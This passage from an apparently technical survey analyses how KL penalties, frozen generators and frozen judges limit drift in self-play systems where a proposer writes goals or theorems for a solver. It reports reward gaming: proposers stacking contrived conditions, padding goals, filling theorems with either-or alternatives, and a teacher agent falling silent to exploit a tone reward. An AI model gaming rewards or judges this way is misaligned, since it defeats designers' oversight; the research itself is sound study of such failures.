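At β = 0.01, the proposer generates almost only contrived goals. Moving wholly to them gives a KL divergence of ln(1 / 0.001) ≈ 6.9 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), so the penalty subtracts 0.069 from the reward. Moving wholly to the hard goals gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, and the penalty subtracts 0.023. The reward after the penalty is 0.93 for contrived goals and 0.78 for hard goals. The two are equal at β ≈ 0.044.

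This threshold depends on how much more reward the contrived goals earn and how rare they were to begin with, so a designer can't look it up. Dymetman finds a similar problem with pass-or-fail rewards. To make 90% of outputs pass, β has to be about 0.23 if the base model passes a tenth of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. The same β therefore gives different pass rates for different models. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and working out β from that, which requires an estimate of how often the base model passes.

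### When the solver improves

With the penalty, training pulls the proposer back to its prior shares of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% once the solver becomes equally good at all three kinds of goal, because equal rewards cancel out of the formula for the optimum. Without the penalty, the shares can stay at 2%, 91% and 7%, as described earlier.

But a weak penalty pulls slowly. Under the natural policy gradient, after a total step size of λ, a goal's log probability relative to another goal's has changed by

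(reward gap / β) × (1 − exp(−βλ))

At λ = 10 and β = 0.01, this is 9.5 times the reward gap, compared with 10 times without the penalty, so a coefficient of 0.01 makes hardly any difference in a short run. Once the rewards become equal, returning halfway to the prior takes a further λ of about 69.

### Why the listed coefficient can mislead

The β listed in a paper's settings may not be equivalent to the β in these formulas. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write out the usual objective for GRPO, the group-scored update described earlier. This objective divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. The earlier group of four goals, which scored 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, has a standard deviation of 0.28. Dividing by 0.28 makes the reward differences 3.6 times larger, so a listed β of 0.01 acts like 0.0028 on the original scale.

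Averaging over tokens can matter even more. A goal's total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each of its tokens. If the code subtracts β times the per-token average from the goal's reward instead, a 40-token goal gets a fortieth of the full penalty, and a β of 0.3 acts like 0.0075. Averaging reduces the penalty more for longer goals, which is unfortunate if the proposer already tends to pad them. In the GRPO formula that Lu and colleagues give, the reward term is averaged over the same tokens, so the two divisions cancel. Comparing coefficients across systems therefore requires knowing which version each system uses.

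The penalty's effect also depends on how the code estimates the divergence and where it applies the estimate. Computing the divergence over every possible text is infeasible, so training estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimates, each either subtracted from the reward or placed directly in the loss (the quantity that training minimises). The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between a sampled token's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct update on average. When it is placed in the loss, its effect averages to zero, so it doesn't hold the model near the reference even though the settings list a penalty coefficient. In the paper's runs, this version sometimes made training unstable, probably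 because it still adds noise.

The other estimate, K3, is often used in the loss with GRPO. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, though there it pulls the model toward the reference model according to a different divergence. Subtracting K3 from the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1.

### Evidence from self-play

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* makes the most direct claim that a KL penalty keeps a proposer sensible. A single 3-billion-parameter Llama model acts as both the proposer, which writes requests, and the solver, which answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score. This reward alone would favour any request that leads to low-scoring answers, including gibberish requests. The paper describes the KL penalty as playing a "pivotal role"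 in preventing this.

That expectation is reasonable, since gibberish is extremely improbable under the reference model. But the paper reports no run without the penalty and no value for β. Even with the penalty, the game degenerated into nonsense in some runs. With one reward model, for example, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python whether or not that helped.

The researchers then added a quality score to both roles' rewards. The reference model awards each exchange up to seven points, including one if the user's task is clearly identifiable and another if the instruction is clear and well structured. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. In a model that had already had ordinary reward training, further training with the quality score raised the win rate against the base model from 40.9% to 43.1%, while training without it lowered the rate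 to 40.0%. Both versions had the KL penalty, so this comparison supports the quality score but doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

The paper also includes three of the proposer's requests. The request at 500 iterations was for a comparison of how Montessori and traditional classrooms approach student-led projects. At 1,000, it was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank and surface by itself after 20 minutes. At 1,500, it was for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, with no external dependencies, in under 1,000 characters. All three are fluent, and the last two resemble the stacking of conditions described earlier. Three samples can't establish a trend, but they are what one would expect from a penalty that blocks gibberish but not contrived requests. The prompt may also encourage contrived requests, because it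 calls for inputs that "stress-test" the solver.

The trained model also did worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries. The researchers think this is because their method favours structured, orderly requests.

Yu and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for both roles in R-Few, which adds human examples to R-Zero's loop. R-Few's questions kept a stable length and variety, unlike those in their rerun of R-Zero. They don't list a separate coefficient for the rerun, but they built R-Few on R-Zero's code and ran both on the same infrastructure, so both may well have used 0.01. If so, the human examples kept R-Few stable, and a penalty of 0.01 was too weak to prevent R-Zero's drift. Pu and colleagues' unfiltered loops, described earlier, also collapsed despite a small KL penalty.

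### What a stronger penalty costs

A larger β can lower task performance, which makes it harder to recommend. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Larger values gave lower scores with both of the KL estimates that trained stably.

*PrAg-PO* (Lu and colleagues) describes dropping the penalty as common practice. It compares GRPO, with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, against DAPO, a variant with no penalty. DAPO's benchmark average was 1.5 to 5.2 points higher for each of the three models tested. But DAPO also changes the limits on how far each update can go, so the penalty may not explain the difference.

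In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but came to produce only one route for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs eventually fell. With a penalty, it kept many routes but got fewer training pairs right. Raising the penalty's coefficient increased variety and lowered training accuracy further. They conclude that the penalty helps when the base model is already capable and holds training back when the base model is weak.

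The penalty can also help stabilize training. Large runs often update a model using samples from an older version of it. In that setting, Shah and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.005, with either of the two stable estimates, steadied otherwise unstable training.

All of these experiments trained models to answer questions or find routes, and a penalty may do less harm when applied to a proposer. An infinitely strong penalty on a separate proposer is the same as not training it. With an untrained challenger, R-Zero's solver still made a little under half of the full gain, so any finite penalty should remove at most the other half or so. It is unknown how much of that a moderate penalty would preserve.

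### Goals that disappear

As the household example in the previous section showed, the KL divergence increases only slightly when the proposer stops writing some goals. If the proposer drops a group of goals and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is −ln(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the prior. Suppose thousands of unusual but sensible goals make up 10% of the prior. Dropping them all produces a divergence of 0.105 nats, which reduces the reward by about 0.001 at β = 0.01. A proposer could therefore lose most of its variety and incur only a small penalty, provided it still wrote the most common human goals.

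The optimum in the formula never reduces a goal's probability to zero, but training may not reach that optimum. Wang and colleagues show that, with the penalty, their training process can also stop at points where some outcomes have zero probability.

The K3 estimate behaves differently when it is part of the loss. Shah and colleagues explain that it then pulls each token according to a divergence that is weighted by the reference model's probabilities and becomes infinite if a token's probability falls to zero. If the proposer in the three-goal example chose the kind of goal with a single token, this version at β = 0.01 would settle at about 98.4% contrived, 1.1% ordinary and 0.5% hard. An ordinary goal would turn up about once in 90 proposals, often enough for training to bring ordinary goals back if the rewards changed. The exact reverse-KL optimum at the same β would leave them too rare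 ever to be sampled. This protection depends on goals being sampled, so it would do little for the thousands of unusual goals, each of which might never come up.

### Small coefficients and limited models

A pass-or-fail reward seems to avoid the takeover in the three-goal example. Suppose a goal earns 1 if the solver's success rate is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The hard goals and the contrived goals both pass, so they earn the same reward. As β shrinks towards zero, the penalised optimum approaches the prior restricted to goals that pass, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Hard goals would then have 99% of the probability and contrived goals 1%.

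Dymetman argues that real models may not learn to match the filtered model. A model writes one token at a time, so to match the filtered model it would have to compute, at each token, how much of the remaining probability leads to a pass. Memorising one output that always passes is much easier. When β is small, even a slight gain in the pass rate outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours the memorised output.

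He illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The output passes if the first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each token based only on the one before, so it has no access to the first token when it writes the third. But it can pass reliably by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six passing sequences. A different training objective brought the same tiny model much closer to the filtered model.

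A large language model remembers far more than one token, so the effect should be milder, and Dymetman presents it as a qualitative prediction. But a goal proposer has a similar handicap. Whether a goal passes depends on what the solver can currently do, which the proposer can't see while it writes. If it finds one template that reliably gives a success rate of about a half, repeating that template is the safe choice. (Dymetman also found that gradient training collapsed at small β even when the model could represent the filtered model exactly.)

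### Rewards with no upper limit

Dymetman's proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit. Rewards based on the success rate meet this assumption because they stay between 0 and 1. A learned judge's scores may have no upper limit, and then a few wildly wrong ones can make the penalty ineffective.

Suppose a judge occasionally gives worthless goals enormous scores, and the prior probability of a score above x falls as 1/x². Goals that score above a million then have a prior probability of one in a trillion. If a proposer writes one of these goals in every thousand proposals and otherwise follows the prior, its average reward rises by about 1,000, while its divergence from the prior is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²) ≈ 0.028 nats. If it instead writes a goal that scores above a billion once in every 100,000 proposals, its average reward rises by about 10,000 and the divergence is at most 0.0004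 nats. No positive β prevents this, because the reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

The result depends on errors having a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores become rare too slowly for the KL penalty to offset the gain from seeking them. If extreme scores become rare as quickly as they do under a bell curve, the penalty for seeking higher scores eventually exceeds the gain. Capping the judge's score also removes the problem, though a capped score can still contain ordinary errors like the one in the three-goal example.

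### Simple behaviour that people never show

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty can fail even if the reference model learned to imitate completely trustworthy people. The penalty measures distance from the imitator, which learned from limited data. Suppose the people never perform a certain act, but the data can't rule it out, so the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A trained model that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the people.

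Their argument has four steps:

1. An imitator learns from a limited record. In a situation unlike any in the record, it has to give some probability to acts that people would never perform, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
2. Reward training can find one of these acts and make it much more probable.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are often simple to describe, for example "search for whatever earns the most and do it".
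4. A good imitator prefers simple explanations, so it is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

They prove a version of this for an ideal imitator, which gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the record, with more for shorter programs. For each program that imitates people well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens and then pursues the reward. Both fit the record equally well. If the extra code took 20 bits (an invented figure, and probably far too low), the longer program would keep at least about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Switching to its behaviour would then add at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, to the KL divergence, however long the behaviour lasted, while the reward could keep accumulating.

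More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without reward training. One copy played a student, and the agent being trained played a teacher. The agent had Mixtral as its reference model and received more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies positive in tone. The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. So they capped the agent's total divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

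The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty turn from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply, which the program scores as neutral, worth 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence. Continuing the silence then used very little, since the reference model also predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent established the silence less reliably. A limit of 10 nats lets a model do something that the reference model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". When comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

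They also lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, so the average divergence per token fell. Silence became no less frequent with a limit of 10 nats, and more frequent with a limit of 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

The experiment supports the claim that training can steer an imitator into simple, unnatural behaviour with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the third step, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it gets. It also involved a handful of runs with one model and a crude reward.

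A proposed goal is usually much shorter than a conversation, so a one-time penalty is spread over fewer tokens. But a repetitive goal also incurs its penalty mainly at the start. Once a proposer has written "move the knife to the left drawer, then to the right drawer, then to the left drawer", the reference model assigns a high probability to another move, so each further move adds little to the penalty while making the goal harder for the solver. This may be one reason why a KL penalty is poor at preventing padding, although nobody seems to have measured it.

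Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps the explanations of the human record that are still plausible, and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If people never do something under one of these explanations, the imitator gives that act zero probability, and any chance of the trained model doing it makes the penalty infinite. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the correct explanation is among those kept, the trained model is at least as close to the people themselves as it is to this imitator.

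Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues did not test an approximation. They mention using several models together, but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic. For a goal proposer, the method would also rule out many new goals that people would welcome but that nobody would expect from the record.

### Fluent language that loses its meaning

An older experiment, in Lee, Cho and Kiela's *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), shows what a reward for natural wording can and can't preserve. It used two small models, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. Both had learned from human translations. Lee and colleagues then trained them together, rewarding the first model only for how well the second produced the correct German.

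They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, but the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. "An old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" came out as "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". One version of the model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, and the German model learned to translate it as if it meant "child".

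Lee and colleagues then added a reward for English to which a separate language model assigned high probability. This is half of a KL penalty, since it penalizes improbable wording but not lost variety. With a language model trained on Wikipedia, the English score recovered to 21.6. The English read more naturally but still lost information. The old man's jacket was no longer described as black, and the football player in white and red became "a player of white and red". The model also added stray quotation marks, because they were common in the language model's training text.

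The sentences described photographs, so the researchers could add a third reward for English that matched the right picture. This raised the English score to 23.7 and the German score from 26.9 to 27.9. With a language model trained on image captions, the English score reached 26.2, close to where it had started. With the picture reward, the researchers found no words with swapped meanings, like "punk" for "child".

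## Frozen generators and frozen judges

A KL penalty lets the proposer's weights change but lowers the reward when they do. A simpler approach is to freeze the weights, which leaves no coefficient to tune. Given the same prompt, a frozen generator produces goals with the same probabilities throughout training, so a long run can't make ordinary goals too rare to sample.

But this guarantee covers only what the generator writes from a fixed prompt. Most systems train the solver on a selection of the goals, and many change the prompt as they go, so the solver's goals can still end up far from the prior. The generator and solver also need separate copies of the weights.

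### Choosing the best of several goals

Suppose a frozen generator writes n goals, the solver tries them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In the earlier three-goal example with n = 16, the system keeps an ordinary goal only if all 16 are ordinary, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 18.5%. It keeps a contrived goal if at least one of the 16 is contrived, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

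| Goals written (n) | Ordinary | Hard but sensible | Contrived | KL from the prior | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 66% | 34% | 0.4% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 19% | 80% | 1.6% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90% | 10% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 37% | 63% | 4.6 | 5.9 |

The upper bound holds for any reward:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose a goal outscores a share u of the generator's proposals. Selecting the best of n proposals multiplies that goal's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected goals, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Among selected goals, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.8 nats.

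This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had often treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples rarely include the same output twice, which is usually true of whole sentences. But a success rate measured over eight attempts can take only nine values, so many goals will tie, and if the system breaks ties at random, the true divergence is lower than the formula gives.

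A simpler limit may matter more for a goal proposer. Best-of-n selection can only choose goals the generator writes, so it can't make any goal more than n times as common as it was under the prior. Reward training has no such limit. Still, the table's last row shows that contrived goals can dominate the selected goals without any training if the pool is large enough and selection is strict enough.

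Selection also makes many ordinary proposals very rare. With n = 16, a goal that outscores exactly half of the generator's proposals becomes about 2,000 times less common. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n, or about 12.2 nats at n = 16, for the divergence in the opposite direction. That divergence averages over the generator's original proposals, so it gives more weight to proposals that selection makes rare. These losses don't carry over to the next batch, which starts from the same prior. If the solver improves and the rewards change, 90% of the generator's proposals are still ordinary goals that can be selected.

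### Putting selected goals back in the prompt

The losses can carry over if the system puts selected goals into the next prompt. As an example with invented figures, suppose a frozen generator repeatedly rewrites a goal. It turns a sensible goal into a contrived one 2% of the time, but it rewrites a contrived goal as another contrived one 90% of the time, because language models tend to imitate what is in the prompt. If the first goal is sensible, the chance of a contrived one is 2% after one rewrite, 12% after ten and about 17% in the long run.

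Suppose the generator writes two versions each time, and the system picks a contrived one if either is contrived. The long-run share of contrived goals rises to about 80%. Yet each choice adds at most 0.19 nats of divergence, so anyone checking a single step would see very little drift. Putting a sensible goal back in the prompt would bring the share down to about 4% on the next rewrite.

Repeated prompting can change text substantially even without any reward. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models, each producing a new version of the previous model's text, and tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Biases too small to notice in a single output could build up along the chain, and the texts were drawn more strongly towards particular levels of toxicity than towards particular lengths.

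*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had several models paraphrase human-written texts 15 times in a row. The wording settled into alternating between two small groups of similar paraphrases. Neither experiment involved goals, but both show that text can drift from its starting point when a model's outputs become its next inputs, even if the model's weights are fixed.

### Direct Self-Evolving Optimization

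Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, combine a frozen generator, selection and repeated rewriting in a method they call DEO. They start from the penalised optimum described in the previous section, but try to sample problems from it directly instead of training a proposer to reach it. They adapt Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method that proposes random changes to a sample and accepts or rejects each one. A round goes like this:

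1. A frozen base model writes 2,000 competition-style maths problems, each on one of eight topics such as modular arithmetic.
2. The same frozen model sees one of these problems and writes a structurally different version. It can generalise the problem, add a condition that interacts with the existing ones, ask for an input instead of the output, change what the problem asks for, or swap a concept for its counterpart, such as a maximum for a minimum. The prompt forbids merely changing the numbers.
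3. The current solver answers the new version nine times. The version's score is R-Zero's reward, 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, with p measuring agreement among the answers as before, minus a repetition penalty.
4. A version that scores at least as well as the old one replaces it. A version that scores lower by d replaces it with probability exp(−d/β), where β is 0.1. If one answer switches sides, the score usually changes by 2/9, and a drop of that size gets through about 11% of the time.
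5. After five passes through the pool, the system keeps problems with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8 and trains the solver on the majority answers. The next round starts with 2,000 new problems.

Deng and colleagues compared DEO with R-Zero and with a version that skips the rewriting. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds:

| Solver | Before training | No rewriting | R-Zero | DEO |
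|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

DEO took 52–61% less time than R-Zero on the same hardware. Its lead in accuracy is less certain, because the gaps are small and R-Zero was ahead with the 4B model after each of the first two rounds, but DEO is still competitive. Even without rewriting, the frozen generator produced 52–84% of DEO's improvement, depending on the solver.

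Rewriting made the problems more useful for training. With the 4B model, it raised the share of problems in the target range of agreement from 51% to 69%. DEO never updates the generator, so it can use a model whose weights are private. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and rewrote the problems, the 4B solver's average rose to 49.6.

Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether the problems stayed human-like. In one published example, a calculation with modular powers becomes a question about the smallest power that works, which could easily come from a textbook. In another, the model replaces some divisibility conditions and adds another constraint, which looks more like the stacking of conditions that R-Zero and Absolute Zero also reward. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a solver's answers may disagree because a problem is ambiguous or ill-posed. Their final check wouldn't catch such problems,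 since it covers only format and problem type, and they instruct the judging model to accept a problem when in doubt.

### What DEO's acceptance rule leaves out

The exact Metropolis–Hastings rule has another factor, which multiplies the exponential in step 4:

[π₀(x′) × K(x | x′)] / [π₀(x) × K(x′ | x)]

Here x is the current problem, x′ is the new version, π₀ is a problem's probability under the frozen generator, and K(x′ | x) is the probability that the rewriting prompt turns x into x′. DEO leaves this factor out because it is intractable. No other part of the rule contains π₀, so the practical version has no term that keeps problems near the base distribution.

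Suppose a new version scores 0.2 higher than the old one but is a thousand times less probable under the base model, and that either version is equally likely to be rewritten into the other. The exact rule would accept the new version with probability e² / 1,000 ≈ 0.7%, whereas DEO always accepts it. Leaving aside the repetition penalty, the exact target distribution can't make any problem more than e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as common as it is under the base model, but DEO's practical rule has no such limit.

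If repeated rewriting alone would eventually settle into a stable distribution in which each rewrite was as common as its reverse, DEO would be anchored to that distribution instead of π₀. That distribution could well contain problems much more elaborate than the base model's own, since two of the rewriting prompt's five options add parameters, dimensions or conditions. Real rewriting probably isn't so well balanced, so there may be no simple formula for where the process ends up.

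Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised DEO makes the solver's answers more consistent across a range of task distributions near the base distribution. The proof assumes exact sampling, and they don't claim that running the practical version for longer would achieve it.

In practice, DEO's main protection is that it accepts at most five rewrites of each problem and starts each round with new problems from the unchanged generator. Deng and colleagues list the lack of memory between rounds as a limitation and suggest adding it. If that memory carried rewritten problems into the next round, DEO would lose much of this protection.

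### A frozen judge for a trained proposer

Designers can also train the proposer but freeze the model that judges its goals. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* tests this with theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The solver tries to prove 3,323 theorems, which software translated into Lean from problems ranging from grade school to undergraduate level. The solver, the proposer and the judge, called the Guide, all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

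In each round, the proposer sees every theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes a related but simpler one. The solver makes eight attempts at each theorem. The proposer's reward for a new theorem is

(1 − p) × the judge's score

where p is the solver's success rate. The first factor is set to 0 if the solver never succeeds or if p is among the highest 30% in the batch. The judge rates the new theorem's relevance to the unproved one from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises (1 if so, 0 if not). Its score is

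relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

A theorem scores 0 if its total is negative or its complexity is 3 or 4. For example, a theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises scores 6 out of 8. If the proposer listed the same conclusion among several unrelated alternatives, the theorem would score 0.

The experiment had four versions and a baseline that trained the solver only on the original theorems. For two versions, the paper also gives the share of theorems the solver would eventually prove, estimated by fitting a curve to its progress.

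| Version | Trains the proposer | Uses the judge | Shows the proposer unproved theorems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best, with a fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No judge | Yes | No | Yes | Second, with a fitted limit of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | No | No | Yes | Worse than both, but better than the baseline |
| No target theorems | Yes | No | No | No better than the baseline |

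### What happened without the judge

Fewer than 10% of the original theorems have conclusions that join alternatives with "or". Without the judge, this share rose above 80% in the proposer's theorems, and their conclusions became nearly ten times as long as the original ones. With the judge, both measures stayed close to those of the original theorems.

An either-or conclusion is probably a good way to earn the difficulty reward. To prove "A or B or C", the solver has to prove only one of the three, so the theorem can be provable but still hard if most of the alternatives can't be proved. The proposer can lower the success rate by adding such alternatives, without any new mathematical idea.

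This is the clearest case so far of a difficulty reward pulling proposals away from human-derived ones. The experiment counts specific features, compares them with theorems based on human problems, and changes only the judge. It also ran much longer than most. The shift became visible at around 4 million model outputs, so shorter experiments with other systems might have ended before anything similar happened.

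Yet the solver did only slightly worse without the judge. The two fitted limits differ by 1.6 percentage points, and refitting the curve on random halves of the data gave the full system's limit a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The full system was ahead throughout, so the judge probably helped. But someone watching only the solver's score would have had little warning that the theorems had become so convoluted. The version without the judge even produced more usable training theorems for the solver than the full system.

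The full system also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never proved. After 6.3 million model outputs, its 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

In the version without target theorems, the prompt asked for a theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but the reward depended only on the success rate. The proposer wrote many difficult theorems that did not help the solver prove the original ones. The prompt's wording was evidently not enough to counter the reward.

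### Why the frozen proposer fell behind

The frozen proposer couldn't learn to write convoluted theorems, but it also couldn't adapt as the solver improved. The solver soon learned to prove the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, so fewer and fewer were hard enough to be useful. Once none were, the solver was effectively training on the original theorems alone, as in the baseline.

Adding the judge to this version would have made no difference, because the judge's score affects only the proposer's reward, and a frozen proposer doesn't learn from rewards. The researchers could have used the judge to filter the proposer's output instead, but that would have left the solver with even fewer theorems.

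The cost of not training the proposer varies between systems. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), where the proposer writes optimisation problems with a story and code, leaving it untrained lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 75.1%, averaged across benchmarks. Removing the store of earlier problems lowered it further, to 72.9%. (A later section covers a version of R-Few with an untrained proposer.)

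In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, rewarding the proposer for difficulty raised average coding accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9%, but average mathematics accuracy was 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it. The proposer wasn't truly frozen in the run without the reward, because it shared the solver's weights. There was also only one run without the reward, compared with three with it.

DEO's success is consistent with the Lean result, since DEO ran for three rounds and used rewriting to make problems harder, whereas the Lean system ran for about 200 rounds. Rewriting might have kept the Lean system's frozen proposer useful for longer, but the rewritten theorems could also have drifted, as described above.

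### AlphaProof's fixed generator

A frozen generator may work better when it only has to support a short run on one problem. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's (2024) reinforcement-learning system for formal mathematics, uses one this way. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

When AlphaProof works on a hard problem, a fixed Gemini model first writes many variants of it. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, a copy of the trained prover then trains on these variants and the original problem. The prover needs the variants only until it solves that one problem, so exhausting them is less of a concern than in a 200-round run.

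Starting every variant from a human-written Olympiad problem also keeps odd variants from becoming the starting point for odder ones. Similarly, a person could set a household robot's main goal, and a frozen model could propose practice tasks for that goal. The overall purpose would still come from a human, although some of the practice tasks might be strange.

### How long a judge can stay frozen

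A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout training, but people have to choose that standard first. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the researchers did a long test run, read the generated theorems, and revised the judge's prompt to give lower scores to theorems with the flaws they found. They also trained the judge beforehand on 2,048 example ratings written with GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the rate at which it followed the required output format from 55% to more than 99%.

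The rubric therefore reflects faults that people had already seen. The researchers then measured the judge's success partly by the number and length of either-or conclusions, but the rubric directly penalises overly complex conclusions. The theorems could have become odd in some other way without affecting either measure. The solver's progress is more independent evidence that the theorems were useful, but it doesn't show that they were natural.

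Even a careful rubric can have gaps. Under this one, a theorem that copies the one in the prompt gets 0 for relevance but can still score 3 out of 8 if it has a simple conclusion and no redundant premises. Copying doesn't help the proposer in this system because the solver hasn't proved the theorem in the prompt, and the proposer gets no reward if the solver fails on the copy too.

*CompassPlay* uses the same 3,323 theorems but prompts the proposer with ones the solver has already proved. It rewards a new theorem if training on its proof would push the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on the original theorem's proof. Near-copies of the theorems in the prompt do very well under this reward, and by round 75 they made up 96% of the eligible theorems, compared with fewer than 1% from round 40 onwards under a plain difficulty reward. Multiplying the reward by a measure of the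 difference in wording suppressed the copying.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* argues that a frozen judge probably won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a theorem a useful stepping stone will change as the solver improves. It suggests training the judge to give high scores to theorems that soon lead to a proof of the target. This would probably make the judge better at recognising useful theorems, but its tendency to score clear and natural ones highly would no longer be fixed. If convoluted theorems helped the solver, the judge would learn to give them high scores too.

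*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) makes a similar case against freezing the judge and tests one that keeps training. It argues that once the solver has learned everything a fixed judge can distinguish, further training doesn't improve it. The J-Zero judge trains on pairs of answers in which how each was produced suggests which is better. For example, it learns to prefer the solver's answer to the proposer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. With this judge, the solver kept improving for at least ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero got worse after two.

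J-Zero's judge scores answers, though, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's answers score badly. Apart from penalties for repetition and bad formatting, the reward doesn't measure the quality of the tasks. Training a judge of goals in the same way would be hard, because knowing how a loop produced two goals doesn't show which one people would want an agent to pursue.

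## Resetting the proposer and moving the reference

A frozen proposer keeps its pretrained prior but eventually runs out of goals that an improving solver can learn from. A designer could instead train the proposer for a while and then undo the training. Researchers call this a reset, but they also use "reset" for an operation with nearly the opposite effect.

A weight reset returns the proposer's weights to an earlier or pretrained state. In the reweighting formula, p(g) ∝ p₀(g) × exp(λ × r(g)), a full reset sets λ, the accumulated step size, back to zero, so the proposer writes the goals it wrote before training. A reference refresh keeps the proposer's weights and makes the current model the new reference for the KL penalty. This drops the penalty to zero, so λ can grow again from its current value.

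### How refreshes add up

With a fixed reference and a penalty of strength β, training stops at λ = 1/β. Take the three-goal example with β = 1 and rewards that never change. The first round of training ends at λ = 1, with 0.2% of proposals contrived. If that proposer, q₁, becomes the reference for a second round, the new optimum is

q₂(g) ∝ q₁(g) × exp(r(g) / β) ∝ p₀(g) × exp(2 × r(g) / β)

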